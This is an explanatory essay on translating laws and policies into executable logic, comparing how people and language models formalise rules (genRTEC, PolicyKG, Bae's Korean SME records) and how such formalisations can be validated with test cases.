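The analyst also has to decide which texts to interpret. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) points out that the law includes unwritten norms from court decisions and legal scholarship, and proposes that experts compile these before anyone writes formulas. This differs greatly from the older view that coding law is largely literal translation. Researchers now question that view, according to *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive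 Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024).

### When several people formalise the same law

Programmers can turn even a seemingly simple rule, such as a speed limit, into software that gives very different results. Robohub's *We Robot conference 2 law as algorithm* describes an experiment by Woodrow Hartzog, Greg Conti and two colleagues in which 52 programmers wrote software to enforce speed limits. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the programmers worked separately on data from one car's hour-long commute, and the number of mock tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

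If the sensor takes a reading every second, a driver who speeds for five minutes could get one ticket or 300. Similarly, if a coach emails thirty readings to an outsider, the vault's designer has to decide whether to count one breach or thirty.

Those programmers had no legal training. Witt and colleagues tested three people who did. The three separately translated sections of Australia's Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic, with up to seven and a half hours for each of two rounds. Before the second round, they met for two hours to agree on names for the key terms. A program then measured how many terms and rules each pair of coders shared:

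| Average similarity | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.0% |
| Terms, after clean-up | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules, after clean-up | 16.9% | 38.7% |

The clean-up standardised capital letters and tenses, removed filler words and repaired rules that wouldn't run. The two rounds covered different sections of the Act, so the meeting may not have caused all of the improvement.

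These figures probably overstate the legal disagreement, because the program compared wording. One coder can write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another can split it into two without changing any verdict. Coders also differed in how finely they divided the text. For an exception that covers "research or study", one coder used a single term and another used eight.

Some of the differences were more serious. The Act lists five matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider when judging whether a use is fair. One coder wrote them as plain facts, which removed the obligation to consider them. In the published extracts, two of the three coders also omit the fifth matter, how much of the work somebody copied. The coders marked vague phrases such as "sufficient acknowledgment" with an asterisk to show that a person has to interpret them.

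Comparing the verdicts that formalisations give is a better test than comparing their wording. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models formalise ten provisions of EU law as trees of conditions joined by "and" and "or". For each pair of trees, a solver searched for cases in which they gave different verdicts. Among the 304 pairs with enough concepts in common to compare, about half disagreed on at least one case. Pairs that shared more of their structure were hardly more likely to agree.

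One case concerned a system that police use to infer people's race from their faces. Under four of the formalisations, the EU's AI Act prohibits it. Four others don't require the police to have acquired the data lawfully, so under those the system falls within an exception for law enforcement. Commentators on the Act disagree about the same exception, so the split isn't simply a failure of the models. But the models were given only the text of each provision, and lawyers with guidelines and court decisions might agree more often.

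Disagreements like these become a practical problem when each agency or software company writes its own code for the same law. The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) lists duplication and inconsistent implementation among current problems and seeks views on a shared framework. A single official version would make decisions more consistent, but any misreading in it would affect everyone.

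### genRTEC and carefully prepared English

Kouvaras and colleagues tested how well language models write rules for RTEC, the event-tracking system based on the Event Calculus. Their method, genRTEC, published in September 2026, first teaches a model RTEC's language with a few examples. It then lists an application's possible events and describes each concept in English for the model to translate into rules. The model gets no feedback on its answers.

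The researchers ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 five times each on seven applications. Three were protocols for negotiation, voting and argumentation. The others covered ships, public transport, surveillance video and clinical guidelines. Two measures compared the results with hand-written rules:

- The *f1-score* compares what the rules compute, such as the periods when a buyer is under an obligation. It combines the share of computed periods that are correct with the share of correct periods that the rules find.
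- *Syntactic similarity* compares the rules themselves, as an estimate of how much work a person would need to correct them.

In all six applications with data, at least one model had a perfect or nearly perfect F1 score. Claude's score was perfect in four and nearly perfect for ships, and GPT-5's was perfect for argumentation. There were no data for the clinical guidelines, but the generated rules were almost identical to the hand-written ones. Stronger models have appeared since and would probably do better.

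One of the remaining errors was treating "or" as "and". In the argumentation protocol, a concession takes effect if it is unobjectionable or nobody objects. Claude sometimes required both, so many valid concessions had no effect. A similar mistake in the vault could turn "the coach may forward data if the patient agrees or there is an emergency" into a rule that requires both, which would prevent the coach from forwarding an unconscious patient's data in an emergency.

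Gemini sometimes left out the rule that clears votes before a new round, so old votes could affect the next result. GPT-5 and Gemini sometimes added the merchant to a buyer's duty to send a payment order to a server. This lowered the f1-score because the names no longer matched, although the duty applied at the right times. Other rules were merely unnecessary.

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, also found that models changed "or" to "and" when translating an Australian telecommunications code. In another example, a model lists four conditions under which a company may close a complaint but omits the general ban on closing complaints. Without that ban, the translation doesn't forbid the company from closing a complaint even when none of the conditions is met.

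genRTEC's results are strong evidence about translation but weak evidence about interpretation. The researchers wrote the English descriptions themselves, numbered the alternatives, and stated when each condition starts and stops. They had already made the choices that a contract or statute leaves open. For five of the applications, the hand-written rules were also public, so the models might have seen them in training. The researchers kept their argumentation rules private, and GPT-5 still matched them.

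### PolicyKG and a university's policies

PolicyKG, from August 2026, starts from real policy documents. Kaewsawee et al. applied it to 81 pages of policies from the Asian Institute of Technology, using Mistral 7B, a small language model. It works in four stages:

1. It extracts sentences from the documents. There were 1,663.
2. It identifies the rules and labels each as an obligation, permission or prohibition. It found 443 rules.
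3. It writes each rule as a formula in first-order logic with operators for obligation, permission and prohibition.
4. It converts the formulas into SHACL, a standard language for checking data.

*First-order* logic can be used to generalize about individuals, as in "every student", but not about their properties. The rule "Visiting professors have every privilege that permanent staff have" therefore seems to need a *higher-order* logic, although a drafter can often stay within first-order logic by treating each privilege as an object.

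Kaewsawee et al. found no rule among the 443 that needed higher-order logic. From this they calculate, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 0.67 per cent of such rules would need it. But this estimate holds only if the audit missed nothing. A program searched every rule for six patterns that suggest a need for higher-order logic, and one researcher read only the 92 rules that the model had failed to formalise.

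The model produced well-formed formulas for the other 351 rules, or 79.2 per cent. Most of the failures involved long sentences, lists, or several clauses joined by "and" or "or", so they reflect the limits of the translator more than those of the logic. PolicyKG converted the failed rules directly into SHACL.

A well-formed formula can still be wrong. One of the paper's illustrations starts with "All students must pay tuition fees before each semester". The formula is

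∀x (Student(x) → O(payFee(x))),

which means that every student ought to pay a fee. The deadline and the word "each" have gone, and the final check only requires at least one payment. First-order logic could express both, for instance by adding semesters and dates. The audit therefore supports the claim that this university's policies *can* fit the logic, but it doesn't show that PolicyKG's formulas preserve their meaning.

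Even labelling the rules can be difficult. The model labelled 86.9 per cent of them correctly, but it labelled 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations. On a set of lease contracts, it identified almost no permissions, because leases use the phrase "shall be entitled to" to give tenants permission and the model treated "shall" as a sign of obligation. A larger model would probably handle that phrase better.

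The model had trouble with naming, as Witt's coders had. On 15 rules from EU data-protection law, it chose the official name for a property once without a list of permitted names and 11 times with one.

### Checking the reference

Both projects mostly judged their output against rules or labels that people had written or chosen. If those people misread the policy, a program that repeats their mistake is scored as correct. Kaewsawee et al. acknowledge that their reference rules, vocabulary and generated rules all came from the same project. They also report that repeated runs on the same machine give identical output, which is useful for auditors but does not show that the rules are correct.

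A hand-written reference is still useful for catching slips such as a missing rule or a misplaced "and", but testing its author's interpretation requires evidence from another source.

Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, wrote a program that applies the legal definition of a small or medium enterprise and compared its results with the annual reports of 1,677 Korean companies, which state whether each company counted as one. Of the 10,901 yearly statements Bae checked, 89.1 per cent matched the program's result.

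The records also helped to test a disputed sentence in the law. When Korea changed its size limits in 2015, companies that no longer qualified could keep their status until 31 March 2018. The disputed sentence excludes these companies from the usual three-year grace period, which could mean only during the transition or permanently. Bae had chosen the permanent reading. The two readings gave different results for 189 of the yearly statements, and the companies' own answers matched Bae's reading in 130 of them.

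Bae found no official ruling on the question and doesn't think the records settle it, because they show only what companies did, and many companies could make the same mistake. In the vault, records might show that coaches rarely notify patients after an emergency. That could mean that coaches read the clause as a remedy for breaches, or that they ignore it.

Using records can still change how well a method appears to work. Bae also had four language models write the rules from different selections of legal texts. For three of the models, his own way of selecting texts showed a smaller benefit when he scored the results against the companies' statements rather than against his program.

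### Checks that don't require reading formulas

A new contract has no such records, and the people who understand it best may not be able to read formal logic. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos point out that legal experts need to validate formulas based on data-protection law but are unlikely to know the notation.

Test cases are the simplest solution. Somebody describes a situation, the patient or a lawyer states the right verdict, and a program compares it with the specification's answer. Witt and colleagues recommend basing tests on decided court cases and starting them early. For the vault, three tests might be:

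| What the coach does | If the notice is a remedy | If every transfer needs a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards without an emergency, notifies after 20 hours | Breaks the ban only | Breaks the ban only |
| Forwards without an emergency, tells nobody | Breaks the ban and the duty to notify | Breaks the ban and the duty to notify |
| Forwards in an emergency, tells nobody | Breaks nothing | Breaks the duty to notify |

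Only the third test separates the two readings, so a specification could pass the first two and still be wrong. Vernie and Grabmair's solver automatically finds cases like the third. Their system selects representative disagreements, and a language model turns them into short stories. This produced 148 questions for the ten provisions. The SLEEC tools also use a language model to explain counterexamples.

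Comparing formalisations can't reveal an error that they all share. In one consumer-law example, two formalisations treated a contract term as not individually negotiated only if the company had drafted it beforehand. The law allows other possibilities, but both formalisations would give the same result in those cases. Some tests should therefore come from people who haven't seen the formal version.

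Translating the formulas back into plain language can catch omissions. The formula about tuition becomes "every student ought to pay a fee", and a registrar would notice that the deadline is missing. Horner and colleagues likewise begin their six-question review by asking whether the rules cover every part of the text.

The translator should see only the formula, because a language model that also sees the original policy may restore the deadline that the formula omits. Even without the policy, the model may add assumptions. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that language models often judged that a legal conclusion followed when the text left the matter open, while a logic solver did so less often. Vernie and Grabmair didn't test whether their model's stories matched the cases that the solver found. Fixed sentence templates leave less room for invented details, though the prose is duller.

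The patient and the coach can answer the vault's tests separately before launch. If they disagree about the third one, their agreement is ambiguous and they can rewrite the clause. People who formalise a statute can't rewrite it, and may have to wait for a court to rule on what it means.
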